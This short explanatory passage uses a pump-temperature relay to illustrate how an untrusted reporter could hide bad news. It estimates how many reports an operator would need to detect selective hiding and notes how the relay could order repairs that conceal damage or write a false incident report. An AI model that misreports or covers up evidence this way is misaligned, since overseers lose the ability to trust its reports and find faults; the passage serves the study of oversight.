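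A long record can reveal more, but it may take many reports. If the relay is honest, 2% of its reports of normal temperatures precede a burnout. If it hides every hot day, the figure rises only to 2.4%. The operator would need about 11,000 daily reports to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Collecting them would take about 30 years with one pump, or less than two weeks with 1,000 similar pumps that all use the same relay.

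The relay may also influence the outcome or the explanation for it. If it can order maintenance, it might have a damaged part replaced before anyone else sees the damage. If it writes the incident report, it can blame a motor burnout on a power surge. The coordinator would still know that the motor had failed, but it would need an engineer independent of the relay to find out why.
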